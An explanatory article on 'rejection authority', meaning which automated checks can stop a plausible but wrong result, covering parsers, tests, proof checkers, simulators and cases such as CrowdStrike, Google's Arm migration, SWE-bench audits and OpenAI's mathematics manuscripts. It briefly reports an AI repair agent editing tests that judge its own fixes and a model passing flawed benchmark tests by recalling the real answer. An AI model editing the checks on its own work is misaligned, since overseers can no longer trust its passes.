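# Rejection authority in automated decision pipelines: which checks can veto a plausible but wrong result, and who owns the final call

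## What is rejection authority?

Rejection authority is the power of a named check or person to keep a result out of use, rather than only comment on it. The term comes from work on automated pipelines, in which software, increasingly AI, proposes chip designs, program code, research findings or decisions about people, and other software and some people decide what happens to each proposal. A compiler that blocks a faulty program from being built has rejection authority over that program, and an engineer has it over a bridge design if construction can't start without their signature. A reviewer doesn't have it if the project lead can ignore their remarks, even when the remarks are good.

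Automated decision pipelines run as loops in which a system proposes a result, checks examine it, and a person or machine then acts on it or sends it back for another attempt. Commitment is the step at which people or machines act on the result and it becomes hard to undo, such as when a factory starts making a chip, a bank refuses a loan, or code goes out to customers. A gate is a point in the loop that a result cannot pass unless a stated check accepts it. A gate can err by letting a wrong result through (a false acceptance) or by stopping a correct one (a false rejection). A gate that stops everything avoids all false acceptances but is useless because no correct result gets through.

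### Why looking right is weak evidence

Looking right used to be some evidence that a chip design worked. Making a convincing design took a skilled person weeks, and people who could do it could mostly produce a working one too. Generative models weaken that evidence because they can produce convincing designs with almost no effort, whether or not the designs work.

Plausibility is evidence that a result is right only to the extent that right results look plausible more often than wrong ones. Suppose one result in ten is right, and 95% of right results and 20% of wrong ones look plausible. A plausible result then has about a 35% chance of being right. If a more fluent generator raises the 20% to 90%, that chance falls to about 10.5%, barely above the 10% chance for any result before it is checked.

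Vijay Janapa Reddi of Harvard starts from this problem in Architecture 2.0 (2026), a book on AI-assisted chip design whose preview edition dates from July 2026. He argues that once plausible designs are easy to produce, the scarce work is showing that one of them deserves commitment. His first example is Zillow, an American property company that bought homes at prices taken from a forecasting model. When the model's estimates drifted away from resale prices, no check in the process was fast enough, or trusted enough, to reject the bad purchases before the money was gone. Zillow closed the home-buying business in 2021, wrote down its stock of houses by roughly $300 million and cut about a quarter of its staff. The diagnosis is Janapa Reddi's own, and a business can fail for several reasons, but the sequence fits his argument because Zillow could make offers at almost no cost and had to spend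 a great deal to find out whether they were good.

Rejection therefore limits how fast a loop can run. If a generator produces ten times as many candidates but the checks can process no more than before, either the queue grows or the standard drops.

### The definition and its origin

The phrase is new. It appears in the 25 June 2026 version of Architecture 2.0's *Design-Loop Card and Review Rubric* (2026), an appendix to the book, and has its own section in *Feedback, Evidence, and Trust* (2026), the book's chapter on when to believe what an automated loop produces. Janapa Reddi gives a working rather than a formal definition there. As an item in a review, rejection authority "names the independent check that can say no", and the reviewer asks what could stop a plausible but unsupported result. Other fields have long had the same power under other names: signoff in chip engineering, certification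 in aviation, release rules and rollback in software operations, and peer review at journals.

Janapa Reddi uses "rejection authority" for both the power to reject a result and the check that holds that power, so a simulator can be "a rejection authority". This is harmless with one simulator and one engineer but becomes confusing when several programs and people share a gate. His definition also includes independence, the degree to which a check's mistakes are unrelated to those of the system it checks. A check with little independence can still stop results, but it will stop too few of the wrong ones.

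A revision of the appendix dated 14 July, also part of Architecture 2.0, distinguishes more finely between the observable condition that counts against a result, the check that tests for it, the person or policy with authority to act on the test, and the consequence. For a chip that must meet a frame deadline, the condition might be a frame time above 8 milliseconds, the check a simulator, the authority a project rule, and the consequence a redesign.

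The finer distinctions change at least one verdict. The 6 July version of Architecture 2.0 listed a simulator crash among the things that can reject a design. The later version treats a crash as a fault in the testing environment, which counts against the design only if someone wrote a rule saying so beforehand. Every pipeline needs such a rule to decide whether to block a result (fail closed) or let it through (fail open) when a check returns no answer.

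Rejection authority is also one of nine entries that Janapa Reddi requires of any claim about a design. In Architecture 2.0's *Architectural Claims and Design Loops* (2026) he writes a claim as

C = ⟨W, B, D, J, K, E, R, M, H⟩

where W is the workload or scenario that the design must serve, B the baseline for comparison, D the set of permitted designs, J the objectives, K the constraints, E the evidence, R the rejection authority, M the strongest commitment that the evidence supports, and H the person or body that decides. R and H are separate entries. The check that can stop a result is one thing, and whoever answers for using the result is another.

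A mistake in the scenario entry can be serious, even though the entry looks like a formality. The builders of the Ariane 5 rocket reused a navigation component that had flown correctly on Ariane 4. On the new rocket's faster trajectory, a number overflowed, and the vehicle destroyed itself about forty seconds after launch. Fidelity is how closely a test or simulation reproduces the conditions of actual use. The evidence from Ariane 4 was sound for that rocket, but it had poor fidelity to the new flight.

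### Six families of checks

Janapa Reddi sorts the checks that can hold rejection authority into six families. His examples come from chip design, but most have counterparts wherever software makes proposals.

| Family | Typical means | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and interface checks | Parsers, type checkers, format validators | A result too malformed to enter the pipeline |
| Functional checks | Unit tests, reference outputs, formal proofs that two circuits behave alike | A result that computes the wrong thing |
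| Model and workload checks | Replay of a known baseline, calibration, sensitivity studies | A good score earned outside the conditions that the measurement covers |
| Implementation checks | Limits on timing, power and area; the factory's design rules | A design that breaks a physical limit |
| Operational checks | Release to a few users first, monitoring, rollback, security and incident review | A claim that does not survive real service |
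| Expert review | Design review, review of waived warnings, the decision to commit | A result whose evidence is too weak for the proposed step |

Expert review differs from the other families of checks, which test whether a result meets some condition. Experts judge whether all the evidence together is enough, and they can let a result pass as well as stop it. They may grant a waiver, a recorded decision to proceed even though a check has rejected the result. They also deal with residual risk, the chance and size of harm that remain after every check has run. In risk acceptance, a named person or body formally agrees to bear that risk.

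Having every family of check does not settle what each check looks for. For about two decades, processor designers raised one visible metric, instructions completed per clock cycle, by letting chips guess ahead and share internal structures between tasks. The chips passed functional tests throughout because the guessing produced correct answers. In 2018, researchers used the Spectre and Meltdown attacks to show that the same structures leak data across security boundaries. In Architecture 2.0, Janapa Reddi counts this as a missing gate, because nobody had given any check the power to test for this whole class of problem.

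A working rejection also takes more than a check. Janapa Reddi requires the people who run the loop to know which check applies, know what follows a rejection, and record the rejection as evidence. If they don't know which check applies, a result can reach commitment while everyone assumes that some other check covered it. They need to know what follows a rejection because discarding the candidate is only one possible response. The fault may lie in a badly defined workload, a generator with too much freedom, or a claim that would hold if narrowed. Sometimes the right response is to escalate the result to a stronger check or a more senior person instead of accepting or rejecting it. Without a record of rejections, the loop will propose the same failures again, and reviewers cannot tell which alternatives the accepted result beat.

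### The commitment rule

Janapa Reddi condenses all this into a rule. In words and symbols, the loop may commit to a result x at level k only if

valid(x) and E_k(x) ≥ τ_k and ρ_k(x) ≤ ρ_max,k

Here x is the candidate, for instance a generated chip design, and k is the level of commitment, from throwaway exploration to steps that nobody can undo. valid(x) is true when the candidate breaks none of the declared contracts, meaning it runs the required instruction set and connects to its neighbours as specified. E_k(x) is the evidence gathered for x at level k, and τ_k (tau) is the amount of evidence required at that level. ρ_k(x) (rho) is the residual risk, and ρ_max,k is the most risk the organisation will tolerate at that level. If any of the three conditions fails, the loop must reject, revise or escalate. If what is missing is evidence, the claim can also drop to the highest level that the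 existing evidence supports.

The "and" matters most because a result must meet every condition. Each condition is a hard constraint, which a result either meets or fails, and a good score on something else cannot offset a failure. An invalid design therefore stays invalid however much evidence supports it. Most automated search instead adds speed, energy and cost into one score and tries to maximize it, so a large enough gain in speed will outweigh a violation of anything else in the sum.

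The rule has little mathematical content, as Janapa Reddi admits. It represents evidence and risk as single numbers only for brevity; in practice each is a checklist. The thresholds are policy choices, so two careful teams could set them differently and reach opposite decisions about the same design. He says that claims meant for comparison across teams need thresholds from a shared protocol. He is not quite consistent about what validity covers. One passage restricts it to declared contracts, but another, a few paragraphs later, counts a design that exceeds its power target as invalid. He also doesn't intend the rule to make the decision for the engineer, so the three conditions are best read as necessary but not sufficient for commitment.

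### Three chip designs and two limits

Architecture 2.0's *Running the Lighthouse Loop* (2026) shows the rule in use. It takes three ways of organising a small processor for a mobile extended-reality headset through one turn of a loop. The candidates are a vector extension, which lets the main processor handle many numbers at once, a separate accelerator only loosely connected to the rest of the system, and a block that shares memory with the main processor. Each design must finish a frame within 8 milliseconds (ms) and draw no more than 3 watts (W). Janapa Reddi constructed the numbers for the lesson rather than measuring them on a chip or in a real simulator.

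The first check is a proxy, a measurement that takes little compute and is used in place of the quantity of interest. It counts arithmetic operations but ignores most of the overhead of moving data to and from them. The second is a simulation-stage estimate, which includes that overhead.

| Design | Proxy: time, energy per frame | Simulation stage: time, energy per frame | Average power | Outcome |
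|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector extension | 7.6 ms, 22 mJ | 9.5 ms, 24 mJ | 2.5 W | Rejected: too slow |
| Accelerator with a loose connection | 4.5 ms, 12 mJ | 8.8 ms, 28 mJ | 3.2 W | Fails both limits: too slow and too much power |
| Shared-memory block | 6.0 ms, 16 mJ | 6.5 ms, 18 mJ | 2.8 W | Goes on to the next stage of study |

Dividing millijoules (mJ) by milliseconds gives watts, so the power column follows from the one before it. For example, 28 divided by 8.8 is about 3.2. The same division on the proxy's figures gives 2.9 W for the vector extension and 2.7 W for each of the others. All three designs therefore meet both limits on the proxy's figures. A pipeline that relied on them would have rejected nothing and picked the accelerator, which was the fastest and used the least energy, both by a wide margin.

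The accelerator does poorly because its data has to cross an interface to distant memory. Janapa Reddi puts the energy for this at about 100 picojoules per byte, with roughly 100 megabytes moved per frame, and says it accounts for the 16 mJ difference between the two estimates. (These round figures multiply to 10 mJ, so they match only to within an order of magnitude.) The estimate for the shared-memory block hardly changes between the two columns because its traffic stays on the chip.

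In this example the proxy has no authority to reject candidates. It can rank them and raise warnings, but all three go on to the simulation stage, which can reject a candidate only for missing the deadline or exceeding the power limit. The accelerator misses the deadline by a tenth and exceeds the power limit by less than that, so it is rejected, even though it scored highest on the proxy and failed narrowly. With real estimates, such a narrow failure would be worth checking, since a simulation with an error of 10% either way could have produced a false rejection. The loop therefore records the failed accelerator's identifier, the version of the generator that made it, both sets of estimates, the gate it failed and the reason.

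The surviving design advances only to a study at register-transfer level, the stage at which engineers describe a circuit in enough detail for tools to turn it into logic gates. Nobody has yet checked its timing, area or heat, and the power figure is an average that leaves out peaks. Sharing memory also requires the block and the main processor to agree at every moment on what the memory contains, and neither estimate tested that. Under the commitment rule, the evidence reaches τ for an experiment but not for an implementation.

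### Warnings, abstentions, off switches and appeals

Several familiar safeguards resemble rejection authority but do a different job. An advisory warning adds information without stopping the result, as the proxy's output does in the chip example. Much everyday software falls between a warning and a firm refusal. A hard block is a rejection that the operator cannot dismiss, and a soft block is one that the operator can. A soft block that operators dismiss out of habit is, in practice, a warning.

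Abstention is a model's refusal to answer, or its report that it is unsure. It keeps some bad results out of use, but the decision stays with the system that produced the result, and Janapa Reddi insists that a generator must not grade its own work. Abstention helps with cases the model flags as hard, but a plausible wrong result is dangerous largely because the model doesn't flag it and the reader notices nothing wrong.

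An off switch stops a machine rather than rejecting a particular result. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital put new order-routing code into service, but the update reached only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, a reused setting reactivated old code, and the server began sending orders to the market with no limit on the position it built up. The firm lost roughly $440 million in about forty-five minutes. A working off switch would have shortened the incident, but a release gate that checked whether all eight servers ran the right code could have prevented the bad orders. Janapa Reddi therefore uses the case in Architecture 2.0 to argue that the commitment step needs its own gate.

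An appeal comes after the decision, when the harm may be impossible to undo. Architecture 2.0's *What the Architect Owns* (2026) gives the example of published formulas that supposedly matched cancer patients to the chemotherapy that would work for them. Two outside statisticians, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, tried to reproduce the analysis and found mislabelled and shifted data. They were right and had the evidence, but nobody had given them a role in the process before the trials began. By the time their objection prevailed, the trials had enrolled 117 patients. Baggerly and Coombes would have held rejection authority if the trials had needed their agreement to start.

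### Good method under a new name?

The first objection that Janapa Reddi answers in Architecture 2.0 is that none of this is new, because careful engineers have always kept baselines, recorded where their data came from, tested on held-out cases and decided in advance what would count as failure. He concedes most of it. His record of evidence is an assurance case, the structured argument that safety engineers have long used to connect a claim to its support, and his progression from tests that need few resources to tests that need many is what applied mathematicians call multi-fidelity modelling.

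He replies that automation changes who runs the loop and how fast it runs. When a person runs it, much of the rigour is tacit. The engineer remembers why the team dropped a certain test case, or distrusts a suspiciously good number without being able to say why. An automated method lacks this judgment unless someone writes it down in a form the method's checks can apply, and it can pass a thousand candidates before anyone notices that a check is missing. The rigour therefore has to be built explicitly into the method.

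Architecture 2.0 seems right about the practice, but its claim to novelty is less persuasive. The car industry's functional-safety standard already required a written safety case before a design shipped, well before language models were proposing designs. The book extends that habit to ordinary, early, inexpensive design work, where nobody used to bother because people worked slowly enough to catch their own mistakes. Whether the extension is worth the effort has to be tested, and the chip example can't settle it because its numbers are invented. Janapa Reddi's measured case is a migration of production software to a new instruction set, in which builds, tests and a live monitor rejected faulty changes regardless of the automated repair tool's confidence. He notes that this was a software loop and doesn't show that the sequence from proxy to simulation works on silicon.

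## What can a hard constraint checker rule out?

A hard constraint checker is a program that tests a result against a written rule and returns a pass or a fail. Neither the generator's confidence nor a persuasive explanation affects the verdict, so these checkers are a natural first defense against results that only look right. The results they can rule out depend on how they apply the rule and on whether the rule captures what people wanted.

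### How checkers reach a verdict

A parser checks whether a text fits a grammar, a set of rules for which symbols may follow which. It splits the text into units such as words, numbers and brackets, then groups these into larger units until the whole text forms one permitted structure. If it finds a symbol that no rule allows at that point, such as a closing bracket with no opening one, it reports an error. It checks only form, so a parser that expects dates as two digits, two digits and four digits will accept 45/19/2026.

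A type checker takes a program that has already parsed, labels each value with a type, such as number or text, and works out the type of every expression built from those values. It rejects the program if an operation would receive a type it can't handle. The check doesn't run the program, so a pass applies to every possible input. It also rejects some programs needlessly. For example, a strict type checker will reject a program that adds a number to a name, even if the faulty line is in a branch that never runs.

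A test suite runs the program on a set of inputs and compares each output with an expected answer that somebody wrote down. One mismatch is enough to fail. A pass shows only that the program gave the expected answers for those inputs. A function that adds two 32-bit integers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible input pairs, so a thousand tests leave almost all of them untried. People trust the suite anyway because they expect the program to behave similarly on similar inputs.

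A chip design-rule checker examines the drawing of a chip, which represents each layer of material as a set of geometric shapes. The factory supplies minimum dimensions, such as the width of a wire and the space between neighboring wires. The checker measures every shape and gap and marks the violations. A chip can pass and still compute the wrong thing, because the rules only cover whether the factory can make the shapes reliably.

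A proof checker takes a mathematical statement and a proof, both in a formal language. It accepts a step only if the step is an axiom or definition, or follows from earlier steps by one of a small number of inference rules. It rejects the whole proof if any step is unjustified. An accepted proof covers every case of the statement, even when there are infinitely many.

All these verdicts depend on the machine running the checker computing correctly, which it nearly always does. Architecture 2.0's *Loop Patterns Across the Stack* (2026) reports that Google and Meta independently found processor cores that return wrong answers without crashing or giving an error message. At Meta, on the order of one device in a thousand was affected. The cores had passed the manufacturing tests, and the faults were noticed only in very large fleets of machines.

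### Soundness and completeness

A checker is sound if it never accepts a result that breaks its rule, and complete if it never rejects a result that meets the rule. Either property is easy to get alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

| Checker | Rule | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | The text fits the grammar | Yes | Yes |
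| Type checker | The program never applies an operation to the wrong type | Usually, by design | No |
| Test suite | The program gives the right answer on every input | No | Only if the tests demand nothing beyond the task |
| Design-rule checker | Every shape keeps the factory's dimensions | Yes | Yes |
| Proof checker | Every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps | Yes, if its core has no bugs | Yes, for proofs written out in full |

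The table, which describes well-built checkers, shows that rules about the form of a text or a drawing allow a checker to be both sound and complete, while rules about what a program does when it runs force a trade-off. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A checker of program behaviour therefore has to give up soundness, completeness or the guarantee of an answer. Type checkers usually give up completeness, and test suites give up soundness.

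Both words describe how well a checker applies its rule. Neither helps if the rule is wrong.

### When the rule misses the purpose

Suppose a hospital wants a program that sorts waiting patients by urgency score, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. An engineer writes a rule that no score in the output may be lower than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list passes. The engineer adds that the output must be as long as the input, and a program that returns only 3s passes. Once the engineer also requires the output to contain exactly the patients in the input, only a correctly sorted list can pass.

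But on this hospital's scale, 5 is the most urgent score. Every list that passes puts the sickest patients last, and a sound and complete checker will reject the list the hospital wanted. Someone testing the rules with odd outputs could have found the empty list and the row of 3s, but finding the reversed scale takes knowledge of the hospital that isn't in the program or its rules.

### Google's move to a second kind of processor

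In Google's migration of its server software, checkers stopped faulty changes when there were too many changes for people to examine each one. The software ran on x86 processors, and Google wanted it to run on Arm processors too, which use a different instruction set. Christopher, Crossan and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale*, analysed 38,156 code changes from the effort. Google had over 100,000 software packages to port and had moved about 30,000 when they wrote. Even talking to every team would have been too much work.

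An internal tool called Rosie generated most of the changes. For each one, it ran the affected tests, asked the code's owners for a review, and submitted the change once all the tests passed. Google also routinely ran its tests with sanitizers, tools that turn hidden faults such as memory corruption into visible failures. A monitoring system called CHAMP then compared the Arm version of each job with the x86 version in production. If the Arm version crashed or returned errors significantly more often, CHAMP barred the job from Arm machines, filed a bug report for its owners, and tried again thirty days later. Otherwise, it moved the job to Arm in stages.

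CHAMP covers some of what tests miss. A test requires someone to choose an input and write down the right answer, whereas CHAMP takes its input from real traffic and uses the old version of the program as its standard.

In one standardised release system, these automated changes raised the share of applications cleared for Arm from 4.8% to 59.6%. Google rolled back 1.8% of applications in early testing, 1% after fixing some bugs, and under 0.8% in the final phase. These figures include only detected problems, so a job that returned wrong answers at normal speed without raising errors wouldn't appear in them.

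Most of the changes were also easy. Rosie's changes made up 84% of the total but only 14% of the changed lines, and one large batch added the same line to the configuration of many projects. Fixed scripts produced these edits, so the low rollback rate is weak evidence of how well the same checks would catch a generative model's plausible mistakes.

Google built a model-driven agent, CogniPort, to repair builds and tests that fail on Arm. Architecture 2.0 presents it as part of the deployed migration and says that checks that take little compute settle roughly a third of its repairs. Christopher and colleagues report a narrower result. They undid 245 past changes and gave the agent the resulting failures, of which it fixed 30%. They call this result "directional" and acknowledge that some fixes may be wrong in ways that no test caught. The benchmark also includes repairs to tests, which were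 among the agent's most successful categories. A pass is weaker evidence for these repairs because the agent has edited the check that accepts its work.

The 30% matters because Janapa Reddi puts it into a formula for how much a cheap checker can speed up a pipeline:

S ≤ 1 / ((1 − f) + f × (c_cheap / c_hi) + ε)

S is the speed-up over a pipeline that sends every result to the slow check, and its formula doesn't include the number of candidates. The fast check settles a fraction f of the results by itself. It takes time c_cheap, the slow check takes c_hi, and ε is the extra time for escalating the remaining results, as a share of c_hi. If the fast check takes a hundredth as long as the slow one and ε is 0.05, S is at most 1.3 when f is 0.3 and about 6.3 when f is 0.9.

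Only correct verdicts count towards f. Janapa Reddi estimates f at about 0.3 for Google's repairs, but acknowledges that this figure mixes the quality of the agent with the coverage of the checks. The figure also comes from a benchmark on old changes, not from a live pipeline.

### Valid files that were wrong

Format checks are easy to mistake for checks on content. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned industrial shift logs into summaries for the next crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail. A language model read each log and wrote the whole summary in JSON, a common format for structured data. Every output was valid JSON, but none had content in all the required sections. After a busy shift, a crew member could have opened a summary with no events or pending tasks because the model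 had dropped them.

The team found the problem with a stricter checker, which tested whether each required section existed and had content. They then checked whether the value of each summary field was already in the log. More than half were, so they had ordinary software copy those values and left the model to answer narrow questions, such as which section an entry belongs in. Compliance with the stricter rule rose from 0% to 47%.

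The remaining failures all came from shifts in which the operator had logged no system conditions. This left a section of the summary empty, and a reader couldn't tell whether the shift had been quiet or the software had failed. The team changed the software to record what it had examined and that it had found nothing. After these repairs, compliance reached 73% and then 100%.

The 100% is a limited result because the team tested on synthetic logs, 15 of them in the evaluation that exposed the empty sections. The rule also checks only whether sections have content, not whether the content is correct. The last repairs weakened the check further. If the model misses a real follow-up task, the software now records that the model found none, and the summary passes.

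CrowdStrike's outage of July 2024 had a subtler cause, because its checker did look at content. The security company's Falcon software runs deep inside Windows and frequently receives files listing suspicious behaviour to watch for. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a definition file specified 21 input fields for one type of pattern, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. The validator for new files relied on that definition, so it also expected 21.

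Tests missed the mismatch for months because the automated test cases and the first files CrowdStrike sent out all had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field. The program therefore never looked up the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike released a file that required a specific value in that field, and the validator passed it. Falcon tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, read memory past the end of the list, and crashed the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows devices were affected, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reported, and hospitals and airlines were among the organisations hit.

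The new file matched the definition, but the definition didn't match the program. The validator couldn't detect this mismatch because it took its number from that definition.

CrowdStrike changed the validator, but most of its other fixes added checks closer to the running program. A new check compares the two field counts when engineers build the software, and tests now try a specific value in every field. The program now confirms that a value exists before reading it. New files also go to a small group of machines first, which would probably have limited such an immediate crash to those machines.

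### Tests that reject correct code

Test suites also fail in the other direction. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used for about a year and a half to measure how well their models write code. Each problem comes from a repair that programmers made to an open-source project. The model is given a description of the fault but not the tests, and it passes only if the program it repairs passes every test.

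OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, but gave up on it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company had at least six software engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of them had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible for anyone to pass.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced details that the task didn't require. One task was to make a diagram tool read type annotations in code. Its tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed before its behaviour was tested. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that wasn't part of the task as described. For example, one original repair fixed three faults and the tests checked all of them,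 but the description mentioned only one. Another 5.1% had assorted other problems.

The 59.4% applies to problems that OpenAI picked because a strong model kept failing them, so it overstates how common such faults are in the full set. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and the 362 that OpenAI didn't pick may contain more. The figure is troubling because three experts had already independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove these same faults, and OpenAI built the 500 from those that passed.

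Some models passed the unfair tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled when that parameter was added to the real software. Such a test rejects a programmer's working solution to the stated problem but accepts one from a model that has seen the answer.

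OpenAI recommended a successor called SWE-bench Pro and later audited that too. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports serious faults in about 30% of the 731 public tasks. A team that uses a test suite as a gate should therefore sample rejected results as well as accepted ones, so that it can find good code that was wrongly rejected.

### What a proof check establishes

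Mathematics offers the strongest checkers because a proof, unlike a set of tests, can cover every case. Lean, a programming language and proof checker that many mathematicians use, treats a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type, so checking a proof is a form of type checking. A person, a search program or an AI model can write the proof. A small core program, the kernel, then checks it from scratch, so a proof that a model finds after a thousand wild guesses is as reliable as any other that passes.

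When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in use, provided the proof adds no axioms and leaves no gaps. Lean allows added axioms and gaps, but a reader can use Lean to list what a result depends on. The formal statement may still not be the one mathematicians had in mind.

A theorem verified in Lean can differ from the claim a reader takes it to make. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtraction on them stops there, so 3 − 5 is 0. The statement "a − b is never less than zero" is therefore a theorem in Lean, but a reader who takes it as a claim about ordinary subtraction will think the proof supports something false. Contradictory assumptions are worse. Lean will accept any conclusion about numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 3, because no such numbers exist. That contradiction is obvious, but one spread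 over several pages of specialised definitions might not be.

Somebody who understands the original problem therefore has to read the formal statement, with every definition it rests on, and confirm that it means the same thing. No kernel can check this, and the hospital's reversed scale was the same kind of problem. Checking the statement is usually far less work than refereeing the proof, since the reader can skip the proof.

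### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, that an unreleased model had produced. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the collection raw research data and warned that some unformalised results might contain errors.

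The first corrections came a day later. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October over a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting statements. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the sign error, while Infobae, drawing on Scientific American, credits outside experts. Lean catches wrong signs that break an argument once somebody has formalised the argument.

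Lean had no rejection authority over this release, since results without a Lean proof could still be published. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have made the proof check a gate, but it would also have held back results that are probably right, because a missing Lean proof may only mean that nobody has written one yet. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the collection to prove correct or repairable, but he also expects some serious errors and is concerned about most of the results, which have not been formalised.

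Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed whether the formalised results used the intended statements. This matters more when a model writes the formal version, as OpenAI's did for an earlier set of results described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The kernel is independent of the model, but the formal statement is not, so a misreading of the problem could pass into both the statement and the proof.

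A related mismatch has already turned up in OpenAI's best-known result, its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the proof verified in Lean is sound but doesn't support the one in the paper.

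Confirming the rest will take specialists, who are few for any one problem. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of the 722 manuscripts that were close to his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, and he expects the community to need time to accept the results, Infobae reports. A proof can also pass Lean's checks and still have other faults, such as taking its main idea from someone else without proper credit. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in OpenAI's earlier set used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

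## What does a failed simulation prove?

Parsers, type checkers and proof checkers compare a result with written rules. A simulator uses a model of a system, such as a factory line or a chip, to compute step by step what would happen if somebody used the result. It can therefore stop a production plan in which every instruction is valid but the robots can't keep up. Its failures are harder to interpret, though, because "the simulation failed" can mean that the plan is bad, that the program crashed, or that somebody simulated the wrong plan.

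### Four outcomes

| Outcome | What it shows about the result | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| The simulation did not run, or stopped early | Nothing yet | Repair the simulation and run it again |
| It ran, and the result broke a constraint | The result fails under the simulated conditions | Reject, if the miss is larger than the simulator's error |
| It ran outside the range in which its makers calibrated it | Little, whether the verdict was a pass or a fail | Escalate to a test that covers those conditions |
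| It ran within that range, and the result passed | The result survived this test | Accept, but only for a step that this much fidelity supports |

A crash is not evidence against a result until someone finds the cause. Engineers can start by running a known good result through the same set-up. If that crashes too, the fault lies in the simulator or its settings. If only the new result crashes, and does so every time, it is probably the cause.

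A broken constraint is evidence against a plan if the simulator ran the right plan and the violation is larger than the simulator's error. Suppose a line must sort 90 items an hour and the simulator is accurate to within 5%. A simulated rate of 80 justifies rejection because the true rate would be 84 at best. A simulated rate of 100 passes because the true rate would be at least 95. If the simulated rate is 92, the true rate could be above or below 90, so the plan needs a more accurate test.

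A simulator's makers calibrate it by comparing its output with measurements of the real system and adjusting the model until the two agree. The agreement holds only for conditions like those they measured. A battery model fitted between 0 and 40 °C will still return a precise-looking figure for −20 °C. Architecture 2.0 therefore treats calibration as a contract in which the team settles in advance where the loop may use an estimate to rank candidates, where it must escalate, and what stronger evidence could overturn a win. Somebody has to write down the calibrated range and check each input against it, because few simulators flag an input outside it.

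### When there is no answer

While engineers repair a broken simulation, the pipeline still has to do something with the result. Failing closed holds back results that may be fine. Failing open lets through results that nobody has tested. If p is the chance that an untested result is wrong, L the loss from using a wrong one and D the cost of withholding a right one, failing closed is cheaper when

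p × L > (1 − p) × D

If one result in twenty is wrong, withholding all the results is better than releasing them when a wrong result does more than 19 times as much harm as withholding a right one. A wrong drug dose nearly always does that much harm, but a wrong film recommendation rarely does.

The right p is the error rate among results that break the simulator, which may be well above the usual rate, since strange results are more likely to break it. If the check fails open, so that crashes count as passes, a search program that tries thousands of candidates and keeps whatever passes will collect the ones that crash the simulator. Failing closed makes the whole pipeline depend on its least reliable check, and people who lose a day's output to a broken simulator will be tempted to switch the check off. The choice between failing open and failing closed also arises when an AI reviewer returns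 no verdict.

### A language model and a digital twin

A digital twin is a running simulation of a particular real system. Ko and Lin (2026), in *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions*, placed one between a language model and a factory operator. Their factory was virtual, with four lines on which robot arms sort surgical instruments. The language model turns the operator's typed request into a structured requirement. The system proposes three strategies and runs each in the twin. It discards those that break a mandatory constraint, ranks the rest by how well they meet the throughput target, and leaves the decision to the operator.

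Ko and Lin judged 30 test records at seven checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Evaluated | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid input | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| Intent and required fields | 30 | 26 | 4 |
| Structure of the output | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Meaning of the request preserved | 27 | 14 | 13 |
| Simulation ran and produced its evidence | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Constraints met | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Human review | 4 | 4 | 0 |

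Not every request goes through the checks in all the rows. A question about a line's settings, for example, can end after the check on meaning, without using the twin.

Most of the problems arose before any simulation. All 12 outputs had a valid structure, but 13 of 27 cases failed on meaning. In one, the operator wanted a line to handle everything else before scissors, and the system turned this into a first-come, first-served rule. The twin ran that rule as written and reported no deviation. The pipeline later rejected the strategy because its throughput was too low, which was unrelated to the mistake. On a faster line, the wrong rule could have reached the operator as a recommendation.

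Ko and Lin warn that a recorded failure doesn't always mean the pipeline intercepted a request. They scored some checkpoints afterwards from stored records, so the 13 failures on meaning don't show that the pipeline stopped 13 requests. They also fed the system eight deliberately invalid inputs, and it intercepted seven. The eighth gave the production line as "−2", which passed validation and went no further only because the test script cancelled it. When the researchers reviewed the 28 workflow cases by hand, they overturned four of the script's 18 passes and found three correct responses that it had marked as failures.

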